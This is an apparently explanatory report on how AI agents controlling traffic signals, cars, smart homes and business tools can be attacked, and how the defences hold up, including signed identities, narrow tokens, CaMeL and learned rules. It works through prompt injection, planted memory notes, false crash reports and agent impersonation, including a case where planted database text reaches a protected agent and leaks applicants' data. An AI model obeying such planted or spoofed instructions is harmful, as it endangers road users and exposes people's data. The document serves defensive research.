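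The model gives people without access to a device a way to control it. It can turn ordinary words into commands, so someone who could not break into a car's controls can influence the car with a printed sign. It also links things that used to be separate, such as a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers and a motor that opens a window. A stronger password on that motor would not have stopped Nassi and colleagues, because the command came from the resident's own assistant.

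## An AI agent in charge of traffic signals

The traffic signals in the earlier cases did not process ordinary language, so attackers had to fake radio messages or vehicles. Researchers have since designed an AI agent that adjusts signals after a crash or during roadworks. Such an agent could act on a false written report, much as Google's assistant acted on the title of a calendar event. The two attacks analysed below are hypothetical and do not come from real events or experiments.

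### An agent that reads incident reports

Adaptive signals respond to queues, but they usually assume that every lane can carry its normal traffic. After a crash, they may keep giving green time to a blocked road until a police officer arrives and takes over. In *Virtual Traffic Police* (January 2026), Wei, Wang and Yang propose giving the officer's job to a language model. They tested the design only in simulation.

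Wei and colleagues' agent changes a few settings in a conventional controller, and the controller still selects which lights turn green. They argue against letting the model switch the lights directly because it is too slow for split-second decisions, it might invent facts and give green time to a blocked road, and replacing existing controllers would be expensive.

The agent starts with a short description of the time, place and type of incident. It looks up similar incidents in a database and works out which lanes have lost capacity. It then adjusts the saturation flow of those lanes, which is the rate at which a queue crosses the stop line on green. If a lane is completely blocked, the agent should set this rate to zero.

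One of the two controllers in the tests uses a method called max-pressure control. It scores every signal phase and picks the one with the highest score:

score of a phase = sum of (saturation flow × pressure) over its movements

Pressure is roughly the queue before the junction minus the queue beyond it. Suppose 20 cars are waiting on the main road and 12 on the side road, the roads beyond are empty, and both saturation flows are set to 1. The main road scores 20 and gets the green. If the agent lowers the main road's setting to 0.5, its score falls to 10 and the side road, which scores 12, gets the green. At a setting of zero, the main road scores zero however long its queue becomes.

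The other controller repeatedly forecasts queues and replans, much as I-SIG does. Here the agent changes the saturation flows used in the forecast.

A second call to a language model checks the agent's reasoning. It checks whether the agent lowered the capacity of a blocked lane, made a change of a size that suits the incident, and changed only the affected lanes. The system stores the verdict with the incident so the agent can learn from it. In the published procedure, the controller receives the new settings whatever the verdict, although a caption in the paper implies that only verified settings reach it.

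Wei and colleagues simulated an hour of morning traffic at one junction, using the models DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. When a crash blocked a whole approach in heavy traffic, the agent cut the average delay under max-pressure control from 306 to 232 seconds (24 per cent). When roadworks closed only some lanes, it cut the delay by 4 per cent.

The database contained no similar case for an approaching ambulance. In heavy traffic under max-pressure control, the ambulance lost 98 seconds without the agent and 71 seconds on GPT-4o's first attempt. On the second attempt, when GPT-4o could use the stored verdict, the ambulance lost 6 seconds. This suggests that the check improves later decisions but does not stop a poor first decision from reaching the controller.

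Wei and colleagues assume that incident descriptions will come from models that interpret camera images, or from drivers and passengers using apps. They did not test false descriptions. The checking model works from the same description as the agent, so it would probably approve settings that suited a crash that never happened. The false crash would then enter the database as an example for later decisions. Wang and Liu (2025) suggest in *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats* that fabricated reports could also teach a traffic-management model false causes during training, though their experiments dealt with predicting vehicles' movements.

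### Agents on real streets in 2026

Shanghai and Beijing already use AI agents to manage traffic signals, but the accounts published in 2026 do not describe any that read written incident reports.

Shanghai's police use an agent at more than 1,800 junctions, according to *上海公安通过科技赋能精细分配通行资源 智能体治堵为“车多路少”开良方* (周, 2026), a newspaper report that the city government republished on 5 December. The agent analyses data from cameras and other roadside sensors. In the report's example, near the Wujiaochang shopping district, the agent identified the causes of congestion and recommended remedies, and the traffic police then drew up the signal plan.

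However, people may not review every change. *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (2026), a report by China's state news agency 新华社, quotes a police official who said that an earlier Shanghai model only adjusted signals, and did so fully automatically. The newer agent can also recommend changes to the lanes.

In Beijing's Chaoyang district, a system of five agents has managed traffic signals since June and covered 62 junctions by late August, according to 北京日报's *AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026). One agent looks for congestion and its causes, another works out new timings, and a third sends them to the signals. In the Haidian district, an agent covering 19 junctions automatically lengthens a green light by 1 to 15 seconds when a junction is busy, according to 人民網's *北京の交差点19ヶ所にAI搭載の信号機投入 渋滞指数が約19％下降* (2026).

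The Canadian supplier Miovision (2026) leaves more of the decision to engineers. Its generative AI assistant finds junctions that need new timings, a separate program calculates the timings, and engineers review them before sending them to the signal controllers.

A false written report of a crash would therefore have no obvious way into the Chinese systems as their operators describe them. Other false data might still reach them. For example, the Chaoyang agents use internet navigation data, and navigation services usually collect some of their data from drivers' phones.

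### A false crash report, worked through

Suppose two single-lane approaches share a junction with a 60-second cycle. Each gets 27 seconds of green and 3 seconds of yellow, and 600 vehicles an hour arrive on each. A queue crosses the stop line at 1,800 vehicles an hour while the light is green, so the capacity of each approach is:

1,800 × 27 ÷ 60 = 810 vehicles an hour

An attacker uses an ordinary traffic app to report a crash on the first approach. The agent treats that approach as partly blocked, cuts its green time to 12 seconds and lengthens the other approach's to 42. The cycle still lasts 60 seconds, but only 360 vehicles an hour can get through on the first approach. Since 600 arrive each hour, the queue there grows by 240 vehicles an hour, or 4 a minute.

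After half an hour, 120 vehicles are waiting. If somebody then discovers the mistake and restores the old timings, the approach can serve 210 more vehicles an hour than arrive, so the queue clears in about 34 minutes. The last column of the table shows the same attack on a controller that enforces a minimum green of 15 seconds, as in Wei and colleagues' simulation.

| | Normal timing | After the false report | With a 15-second minimum |
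|---|---|---|---|
| Green, first approach | 27 s | 12 s | 15 s |
| Green, second approach | 27 s | 42 s | 39 s |
| Capacity, first approach | 810 an hour | 360 an hour | 450 an hour |
| Growth of the queue | none | 4 a minute | 2.5 a minute |
| Queue after 30 minutes | none | 120 | 75 |
| Further time to clear it | none | 34 minutes | 21 minutes |

I-SIG allows 6.56 metres per vehicle, so 120 vehicles would form a queue of almost 800 metres, long enough to block other junctions in many cities. Over the 64 minutes, about 640 drivers would lose an average of six minutes each. Drivers on the second approach would gain very little, because they already had enough green time.

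Sending the agent a false crash report is tool misuse, since the agent's response would be sensible if the crash were real. The report does not need to contain a planted instruction, so a filter for prompt injection would not catch it. A form that accepted only a time, a place and a type of incident from a fixed list would keep planted instructions out, but an attacker could still use it to report a false crash.

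The attack could also be hard to notice, because an operator who saw a long queue on the first approach might take it as confirmation of the crash. Sensors at the stop line would provide better evidence. They would show vehicles crossing at the full rate during each short green, which could not happen if the lane were blocked.

A backup plan for technical failures would not necessarily help, because all the equipment would be working during this attack. 新京报's *AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026), a newspaper commentary on the Chaoyang system, recommends such a plan, with people ready to take over if equipment fails, the network goes down or the weather is extreme.

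### A false neighbour asks for the plan

Sharing plans between neighbouring junctions helps coordinate their signals. In the Shanghai case, the police set the signals at one junction to start clearing its waiting traffic 12 seconds before the junction upstream released more. If each junction had its own agent, the agents could arrange this by exchanging messages.

Suppose an attacker messages one of these agents, posing as the agent at the next junction. The attacker asks for the phases planned for the next ten minutes and the routes of any approaching emergency vehicles, claiming to need them to prepare. If the agent does not authenticate the sender, it has little reason to refuse.

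The planned phases alone are of little use to an attacker, since anyone at the roadside can watch the lights, but they could help the attacker time a false report. The emergency routes are more sensitive, because a burglar could learn that the police were coming, or someone could obstruct an ambulance. Belgium allows five minutes' notice, so an ambulance travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could still be five kilometres away when the attacker learned its route.

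No lamp changes during this attack, so equipment that monitors the lamps cannot detect it. The agent could reduce the damage by sharing less. A neighbour needs to know when an ambulance will reach its junction, but not where the ambulance is going.

Still posing as the neighbour, the attacker could also try to change the signals by claiming that the road ahead was full and asking the agent to hold traffic back. If the agent shortened a green light in response, the impersonation would have led to tool misuse, and the queue would grow as it did after the false crash report. The attacker could also time a false request for ambulance priority to match a real journey, which would make the request harder to recognise as false.

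### The limits beneath the agent

An agent that adjusts a conventional controller works within limits that engineers have set, including a minimum and maximum length for each green. In Wei and colleagues' simulation these were 15 and 45 seconds, and the minimum rose to 30 seconds for some phases when pedestrians were crossing. The controller also chooses from a fixed list of safe phases. The simulated junction had four, one for straight-on traffic and one for left turns on each of its two roads. The agent could make the controller favour one of these phases but could not create a fifth that gave crossing traffic green at once.

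The conflict monitor, a separate piece of hardware between the controller and the lamps, protects against a controller that breaks these rules. *Green Lights Forever* (Ghena, Beyer and colleagues, 2014) describes one whose circuit board has a physical wire for each pair of phases that may be green together. If two phases without a connecting wire come on at once, the monitor overrides the controller and puts the junction into a safe state, usually flashing red. It does the same if a yellow or red light is too short. The junction stays in that state until someone resets it by hand.

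The timings in the first worked example would not trigger the monitor. Only one approach has a green at any moment, the yellow still lasts three seconds, and the monitor has no information about how many vehicles are waiting. These limits prevent conflicting greens but allow lawful timings that are harmful.

Tighter limits on green times would reduce the harm. In the example, the first approach needs 20 seconds of green per cycle to serve its 600 vehicles an hour, so a 20-second minimum would stop the queue from growing. After a real crash, however, the controller would waste those 20 seconds. That would hardly matter at this junction, because the other approach would still have 34 seconds of green, enough for 1,020 vehicles an hour. It would matter much more in the heavy traffic that Wei and colleagues simulated, where the four phases together needed green for 93 per cent of the time.

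If the agent's tool can change only saturation flows, the limits on green times stay in place. If it can edit all the controller's settings, the agent may be able to change those limits too, in which case only the conflict monitor remains outside its control. Wei and colleagues leave a further safety filter to future work.

### What researchers could command in 2014

Ghena and colleagues showed how much an intruder could do to traffic signals even with a conflict monitor in place. With permission from a Michigan road agency that ran just under a hundred signals, they tested their attacks on a real junction. The agency's junctions communicated by unencrypted radio, and the devices still had their factory passwords. Using a radio of the same make, the researchers joined the network through a junction more than half a mile away and reached the controller at another. The network accepted their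 radio as one of the agency's, and the controller carried out remote commands without authentication.

They could change the lights on command, freeze them, turn every direction red, or alter the minimum and maximum length of each green. An attacker could use this to get green lights along their own route or to disrupt the timing between junctions. Disrupting the timing would be harder to detect, because it would look like poor traffic management. To show what timing is worth, Ghena and colleagues cite an estimate from Boston that better timings at 60 junctions could save $1.2 million a year.

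The researchers could not produce conflicting greens, because the monitor would have intervened. But an attacker could still disrupt traffic by remotely ordering an unsafe combination, which would make the monitor put the junction into its flashing state until a technician went there to reset it. Ghena and colleagues point out that an attacker could disable junctions faster than technicians could restore them.

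When the researchers reported the flaws, the controller's manufacturer replied that it had followed the industry standard and that "it is that standard which does not include security". In August 2014, the US Federal Highway Administration's *Cyber Security Advisory* alerted transport departments to the study and repeated known ways to protect the link between control centres and roadside equipment. The study is twelve years old and covers one agency, so it does not show how many American signals have the same flaws today.

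Someone who sends the agent a false crash report has less power than these intruders, because the report can only influence decisions the agent is allowed to make. But they need less access, since they can send it without a special radio or knowledge of the controller.

Attackers have also tampered with real pedestrian crossings. In April 2025, crossing buttons in several Silicon Valley cities played messages imitating the voices of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and crossing buttons were tampered with again in 2026. These attacks did not involve an AI agent, and those in 2025 changed the recorded messages, not the timing of the lights. They could still put people at risk, because blind pedestrians rely on the sounds these buttons make. A conflict monitor would not detect tampered audio, because it checks the lamps, not the loudspeaker.

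### The same gap in a car's safety check

Other machines combine an AI agent with a layer of fixed rules. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (Eslami and Yu, 2025) analyses a proposed car with two agents, one that interprets what the passenger wants and one that suggests how to drive. Neither controls the brakes or steering directly. Every suggestion first goes through a safety check that uses no AI and applies rules on collisions, acceleration, the shape of the road and traffic law.

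Eslami and Yu conclude that tool misuse and impersonation can get past this check. An attacker could lead an agent to choose the wrong tool or use harmful parameters, or could send it instructions while posing as a trusted user or component. The safety check examines only the resulting plan, which could still obey every rule.

The researchers rated the severity of each threat by judgement rather than measurement, adding four scores, each from 1 to 4. Tool misuse scored 5 out of 16 for a human-driven car with a simple assistant and 15 for a self-driving car with a highly capable agent. Identity spoofing scored 6 and 14 for the same two cars.

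Two small case studies used Llama 3.1. In one, the attacker sent false information from the roadside, such as a lower speed limit because of maintenance work. The agent's target speed fell from about 90 to 36 kilometres an hour on a highway, and from 45 to 9 on a residential street. In the other, the attacker added a note to the passenger agent's memory that the car should not exceed about 45 kilometres an hour because of minor internal problems. Target speeds fell from between 80 and 90 to between 30 and 60, even for urgent journeys.

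The case studies recorded only the speeds that the model proposed, and no car drove at those speeds. The result also follows partly from the design, because a check for dangerous manoeuvres is not meant to reject slow ones. Eslami and Yu call the reduced speeds physically safe, but on the highway, a car travelling at 36 kilometres an hour among others travelling at 90 could cause a crash.

The analysis supports the conclusion about traffic signals, since the fixed rules in both systems check the command but not the reason for it. A car is harder to protect in one respect, because a junction can fall back to flashing red, which drivers know how to handle, while a car that stops on a busy highway creates a new danger. A minimum speed would have stopped the car from driving at 9 kilometres an hour on the residential street, but also from slowing to that speed for children playing in the road.

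## Checking identity and limiting what agents can do

A digital signature would have exposed Peppels's false ambulance but not the calendar invitation that opened the windows. Asking for confirmation should have kept the windows shut, but it failed against ServiceNow's false administrator because the attacker gave the confirmation. Defenders therefore combine identity checks, permission limits enforced outside the agent's model, training that helps the model resist planted text, and checks on each action before it takes effect.

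### Signed descriptions and signed requests

A digital signature depends on two matching keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. Software uses the private key to compute a signature from a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message. If someone has changed the message, the check fails.

Publishers can sign the cards that describe their agents. An attacker can still write a new card and sign it with their own key, so each company also needs a list of publishers it trusts.

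Web requests can carry signatures in the same way. The agent's operator publishes a public key, and the agent signs each request together with the website's address and the time. The address prevents an attacker from using a captured request on another site, and the time limits how long the attacker can resend it to the original site. The password thieves who used a consumer agent's name could not have produced its signature.

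The weakness is that a shop can't refuse every unsigned request, because its human customers use ordinary browsers, which don't sign requests. The thieves could have stopped using the agent's name and posed as human customers.

The main drawback is having to manage the keys. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NCCoE, the cybersecurity centre of the US standards agency NIST, asks how organisations should issue, update and revoke keys, and whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task. If an agent exists for only two minutes, a revocation that takes an hour to reach every service is useless.

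### Tokens for one agent and one person

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that ordinary access tokens don't prove identity and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. It recommends tokens that expire quickly, work with only one service and carry narrow permissions.

A further measure, proof of possession, ties the token to a private key. The service accepts the token only with a fresh signature from that key, so a thief who has copied only the token can't use it. This might not have stopped the Drift thefts, because the attacker was inside Drift's cloud environment and might have copied the key too. If Drift had kept the key in hardware that never releases it, the attacker could have used the key only while inside that environment.

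NIST also warns against giving agents an employee's password or account, because the service then can't distinguish the agent from the person. A token that identifies both is better. When the invoice agent pays a bill, the payment service could check that the bookkeeper and the agent are each allowed to make the payment, and its log would show which agent acted for whom. When one agent passes work to another, the new token should still identify the original person and grant no more authority than the previous one. A message containing "as requested by the admin" would then have no effect without a token to support it.

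None of this stops the small print in the caterer's invoice, because the bookkeeper and the agent are both genuine.

### Proving what an agent is made of

A key identifies an agent but doesn't reveal whether someone has replaced its model or added hostile instructions to its setup. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that can reveal such changes. Omega runs agents in memory that even the cloud operator can't read, and produces a signed report of the exact program, model, instructions and tools in use, and of the other agents involved. A separate component compares every tool call with a policy and records it in a log that reveals tampering.

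Giving every agent its own protected virtual machine scales poorly, because each machine took about 18 seconds to start and a server could hold only about 500. Omega instead runs many agents in one protected machine. It performs about as well as an unprotected system, but it needs particular AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips.

Bodea and colleagues assume that a component behaves as measured once it has passed the check. Text planted in an email arrives after the check and doesn't change the measured program. The report would therefore remain valid throughout a prompt injection, and only the policy on tool calls could stop the attack.

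### Where NIST's work stands

NIST began two efforts on AI agents in February 2026. The first prioritises industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agents' security and identity, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*. The second is the identity project that began with the concept paper, which drew more than 600 responses. On 15 September, NIST (2026) also finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens.

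*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 27 October 2026) sets out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and people should take part when the stakes are high. NIST considers that stopping a confused deputy requires several of these measures together, which fits Hardy's experience with the compiler.

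The ten principles are a starting point for design, not a finished standard, and NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all of them. In November the project was still collecting comments, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now have to use for AI.) The project plans to produce a practice guide with working examples that companies can copy.

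### Permissions that the model cannot change

A developer can write "never send customer data outside the company" in an agent's standing instructions. The model will probably follow this instruction, but it might not. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, propose treating the model the way an operating system treats an untrusted user. The user can ask for any file, but a separate program with higher privileges decides whether to open it.

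Researchers examined four popular agents that people run on their own computers, including OpenClaw. In all four, the check on file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who took over that code might also get past the check. Several of the agents' protections failed against attackers with only modest abilities.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests enforcement outside the model by assuming that the model will attempt the harmful action. The researchers insert the harmful tool call themselves, rather than trying to mislead the model into making it, and check whether the enforcement layer blocks it. The result therefore hardly depends on how easily the model is misled. They also ran the calls with no defence, and some still failed, for example because the data to be stolen had not yet reached the agent. One attack, removing a user, never succeeded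 even without the defence, so a zero success rate for that attack does not show whether the defence works.

Hardy proposed capabilities as the remedy. With them, a user without permission to write to the billing file would have had no reference to that file to give the compiler. An agent can work the same way if it gets references only to the records its current job requires.

Narrow access doesn't have to make an agent worse at its job. In the medical application that Kearns redesigned, attacks through the patient record's text fields fell from 42 to 25 per cent and attacks through the reference database from 31 to 10 per cent. The accuracy of the reports rose from 72.5 to 86.5 per cent.

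### One blocked call in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, attaches capabilities to data as well as tools, so each value carries a record of where it came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. A privileged model sees the user's request but no outside material, and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads the outside material but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

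Suppose a user writes, "Read the new letter from my bank and change my password as it asks." An attacker wrote the letter and chose the password in it.

1. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the letter, extracts the new password and calls the password tool. It has not seen the letter.
2. The interpreter fetches the letter and marks its text as coming from an untrusted source.
3. The quarantined model extracts the password. The interpreter gives the password the same mark, because it came from the letter.
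4. Before calling the password tool, the interpreter applies that tool's rule, which requires the password to come from a trusted source. It refuses the call with the reason "The password does not come from the user."

The letter might also contain an instruction for the agent to send money. The quarantined model might try to follow it, but the model has no payment tool and the program contains no payment step.

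The rule depends on where the new password came from. The interpreter would have allowed the call if the user had typed the password in the request, but it would still have blocked the call if the letter had really come from the bank, because CaMeL cannot check whether a letter is genuine.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

*SecureClaw* (2026) compares three defences on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated tool-using tasks.

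| Defence | Successful attacks out of 629 | Harmless tasks completed out of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 | 29 |
| Progent, which applies programmable rules to tools | 24 | 59 |
| SecureClaw | 4 | 59 |

Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and it completed 49 of 97 tasks. Another 22 failed because the model wrote a plan that didn't do what the user wanted. CaMeL's rules caused most of the other 26 failures. A better model should write better plans, but it wouldn't help with a harmless task that breaks a rule. The test may understate CaMeL's usefulness, because Nikolaou and colleagues developed a rival system and had to adapt CaMeL to their test program.

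Developers can't drop the rules without exposing agents to attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded when the rules were off and the model was MiMo-v2.5. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

One task required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop that could call whichever tool the file named, which gave control back to the file's author. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independently designed defences have trouble with the same few cases, including a user who asks the agent to make the payment described in a document. Tracking the data can't resolve such a case, because the user has told the agent to trust the document.

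CaMeL also checks each tool call as it happens, so it can't easily enforce a rule about the whole job. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for an agent that handles security alerts. In one, the agent disconnected a computer without the required approval, and in another it never disconnected the infected computer. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one of the seven. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the complete plan before any tool runs and caught all seven. The researchers designed the rules to go beyond CaMeL, so the test shows that the gap exists but not how often it matters.

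Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL for them, but the model then processes 1.88 times the usual amount of text. Even with extra checks, an attacker could still mislead the agent with a false cookie notice or small changes to the screen's pixels.

### When one protected agent instructs another

Protecting every agent in a team with CaMeL doesn't fully protect the team. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* with three agents running on GPT-5.2. A user asked the agents to send a summary of all job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained planted instructions to send the data to an outside email address.

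The database agent and the orchestrator both treated this text as untrusted, and it didn't change their plans. But the orchestrator then copied the summary, with the planted text, into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request. Its privileged model read the attacker's words and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outsider.

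The researchers address this weakness by giving each message two channels, one for instructions and one for untrusted data, so that the receiving agent's privileged model never sees the data. In simulated tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0 per cent with the two channels. The last improvement is small because the benchmark's attacks rarely exploited the weakness, unlike the three-agent demonstration, which was built to exploit it. Agents also completed fewer tasks with the two channels, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

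### Rules learned from ordinary work

People have to write the rules for systems such as CaMeL and Progent. AgentGuardian, which Abaev and colleagues published in January 2026, tries to learn such rules by monitoring an agent during legitimate work.

One defence records the order in which an agent uses its tools and blocks any sequence it hasn't seen. It also groups similar inputs and turns each group into a pattern, such as email addresses ending in the company's name, and learns normal working hours, text lengths and processing times. This could stop the export-and-email attack that Abaev and colleagues describe, even if the agent regularly emails exported reports to colleagues, because the attacker's address would not fit the pattern.

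The tests used a research assistant and an IT support agent, both running on GPT-4.1. For each agent, the system learned from 60 harmless runs and was then tested on 40 new harmless runs and 10 that broke the rules.

| | Violations caught | Harmless runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | 10 of 10 | 5 of 40 |
| IT support agent | 8 of 10 | 3 of 40 |
| Both | 18 of 20 | 8 of 80 |

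Because the test included only 20 violations, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 70 to 97 per cent. A false alarm rate of 10 per cent is also a nuisance, since it would block about 20 legitimate jobs a day at a firm that ran the agent 200 times a day. In another six harmless runs, the model made a mistake, such as inventing a file name, and AgentGuardian correctly flagged it.

The learned rules can be looser than they appear. Abaev and colleagues describe one rule as limiting the research assistant to text files in two folders, but the third alternative in the printed pattern accepts almost any text file whose path contains no spaces. The same rule allows the tool to run only between 07:33 and 20:25, so it would block an honest employee working late but would not stop an attacker from accessing unauthorized text files during the day.

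AgentGuardian assumes that nobody attacks the agent during the learning period. Abaev and colleagues also acknowledge that patterns can't reliably distinguish harmless free text from planted instructions, so AgentGuardian would have to detect a malicious support ticket from what the agent does after reading it.

### How often models follow planted text

Models have become much better at ignoring planted instructions since AgentDojo measured a 47.7 per cent attack success rate against GPT-4o. *The Same Zero* (October 2026) tested DeepSeek-chat on the benchmark's banking tasks. It tried each combination of 16 user tasks, nine attack goals and four styles of planted text once, for a total of 576 attempts.

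| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 86.6% |
| Stricter standing instructions | 1.9% | 87.7% |
| The study's own defence | 0.5% | 79.7% |
| A filter on which tools the agent can use | 0.0% | 25.0% |

The filter blocked every attack but also three-quarters of the agent's work. All three attacks that got past the study's own defence changed the user's password, which CaMeL's rule is meant to prevent. The true attack success rates may be somewhat higher, because an audit found 11 harmful tool calls that the benchmark's official check had missed.

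These figures don't apply to every model and task. The teams that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested without CaMeL followed planted instructions three times as often, at 12.9 per cent. Kearns tested five smaller models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, and none resisted all three ways of delivering an attack.

A model trained to resist familiar attacks can do worse on less predictable work. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, on tasks whose steps the agent can't know in advance. Under attack, the model completed 53.4 per cent of these tasks, compared with about 80 per cent on the AgentDojo benchmark. The attack success rate was 1.9 per cent on AgentDojo and more than four times that on the new tasks.

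### Why a low rate can still fail

An attacker who can send one support ticket can usually send a hundred. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Success rate of one attempt | 6 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 23% | 89% | 99% |
| 1.9% | 11% | 62% | 85% |
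| 0.5% | 3% | 22% | 39% |

With no successes in 576 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.7 per cent. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent. If a model always ignores a certain wording, repeating it achieves nothing, and the table overstates the danger. But an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the table shows. *Kairos* (2026) tests for this by having a language model rewrite each planted text over six rounds to get past the defence. A rate measured with fixed wording is therefore a poor guide to how often a patient attacker would succeed.

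*The Same Zero* states in its subtitle that identical attack success rates can imply different guarantees. A model that ignored 576 planted texts might still follow the next one, whereas an interpreter with a rule to refuse passwords from untrusted sources will always refuse them, provided that the rule and its record of the source are correct.

### Checks that fit the time available

The last chance to stop an attack comes just before the action, when a plausibility test can compare the command, or the report behind it, with independent evidence. For example, sensor readings from the stop line could contradict a false crash report. Kearns concludes that a person or system other than the language model should verify a medical report.

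Such a test has to finish before the harm occurs. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a protection relay, the device that disconnects a line in an electricity grid when there is a fault. The relay works on a 4-millisecond cycle. A detector can check whether a recording is forged by comparing its faint mains hum with the grid's known changes in frequency, but it needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal first. The relay would complete 3,750 to 5,000 cycles in that time.

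The detector is therefore too slow to use inside the relay's control loop. Hatami and colleagues suggest using it where there is time to wait, such as when checking whether an operator's command is genuine. Shen and colleagues' camera-based detector for I-SIG was about as slow, but it was still fast enough because traffic jams take minutes to develop.

False alarms also matter more when a machine acts on them. A mail filter that wrongly holds back a message delays it, but a detector that wrongly disconnects a power line causes the damage it was meant to prevent. Hatami and colleagues argue that a detector should not make the final decision in a safety-critical system.

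Simple physical limits are fast enough for any control loop, because they need no evidence about who sent the command or why. The conflict monitor at a junction is one example, and a speed limit built into a robot's motor would be another. But such limits prevent only the outcomes their designers ruled out.

### Asking a person

Human approval works best when the request is rare and looks out of place, as a request to open the windows would have done.

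Many agents ask for approval frequently, and users who have to approve every step learn to click "allow" without reading. NIST compares this to a known attack on sign-in checks, in which criminals send repeated approval requests to a victim's phone until the victim accepts one. An employee who approves 50 tool calls a day approves about 11,000 in a working year, and perhaps one of them will be malicious.

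Asking the user to approve only actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments to new accounts, would reduce the number of requests. NIST also mentions letting the user approve a whole plan at the start. CaMeL already writes such a plan, but the plan won't include an account number that the agent hasn't yet found in an invoice.

Attackers can also target the approval process. In BluePhishing, an attacker gets an administrator to approve a false agent. Hatami and colleagues warn that a forged voice or video could persuade an operator that a dangerous command is justified. An agent can also use the approval channel to ask its user for a password, which would let it impersonate that user.

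### The cases against the defences

The marks below are judgements about each attack as originally carried out or described. "Yes" means the defence, properly set up, should have stopped the attack, and "partly" means it would have stopped some versions or reduced the harm. A dash means the attack did not depend on misleading a language model. Every "partly" under "Model" is there because a model's resistance to being misled lowers the success rate of each attempt, but the attacker can try again.

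| Case | Identity | Permissions | Model | Action | Reasons for contested marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False ambulance signal (demonstration) | Yes | No | – | Partly | A limit on repeated requests would not stop the first false green. |
| False bicycles (demonstration) | Partly | No | – | Partly | A registered rider could still report a false position. A sensor could confirm a cyclist at the junction but not one still approaching. |
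| One car's false reports to I-SIG (simulation) | No | No | – | Partly | The camera-based detector caught most attacks, but nobody tested it against an attacker trying to evade it. |
| Password thieves using an agent's name (real attack) | Partly | No | – | Partly | Without the name, the thieves could have posed as people. Limits on failed sign-ins slow them down but don't make a stolen password useless. |
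| Theft with Drift's tokens (real attack) | Partly | Partly | – | Partly | The attacker might have stolen the private key as well. Narrower access or a cap on exports would have reduced the loss. |
| BluePhishing (demonstration) | No | Partly | – | Partly | The false agent has a genuine identity. A cap on inherited permissions limits the damage, and approval helps only if the administrator is suspicious. |
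| False administrator at ServiceNow (demonstration) | Yes | Partly | No | No | A weaker tool could not have created the account, but an administrator's other tools would remain. The attacker gave the approvals. |
| Planted ticket at ServiceNow (demonstration) | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | The real administrator would see an odd request but might approve it out of habit. |
| Tickets that leaked or encrypted database records (demonstrations) | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Approval has the same weakness, and the ticket sorter ran with nobody present. |
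| False error message to a team of agents (laboratory test) | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | A fixed plan would exclude the extra step, but the team could then not respond to real errors. A user might believe the false error and approve. |
| False Postmark connector (real attack) | Yes | No | – | No | Checking the publisher would have exposed it. An approval screen would not have shown an address that the connector added later. |
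| Calendar invitation that opened windows (demonstration) | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Most residents would refuse, but one used to approving requests might not. |
| Misleading sign in front of a robotic car (demonstration) | No | No | Partly | Yes | Driving forward is within the car's permissions. A distance sensor could stop it before the obstacle. |
| Altered messages between a vacuum robot and its model (demonstration) | Yes | No | – | Partly | A physical limit could prevent a collision but not unwanted cleaning. |
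| False crash report to a traffic agent (hypothetical) | Partly | No | No | Partly | A registered driver can lie, and the report contains no planted instruction to resist. A minimum green shortens the queue, and stop-line sensors reveal the error only after a few cycles. |
| False neighbour asking for signal plans (hypothetical) | Yes | Partly | No | No | Sharing only arrival times would protect the ambulance's route but not the signal plan. No lamp changes, so there is no physical action to check. |
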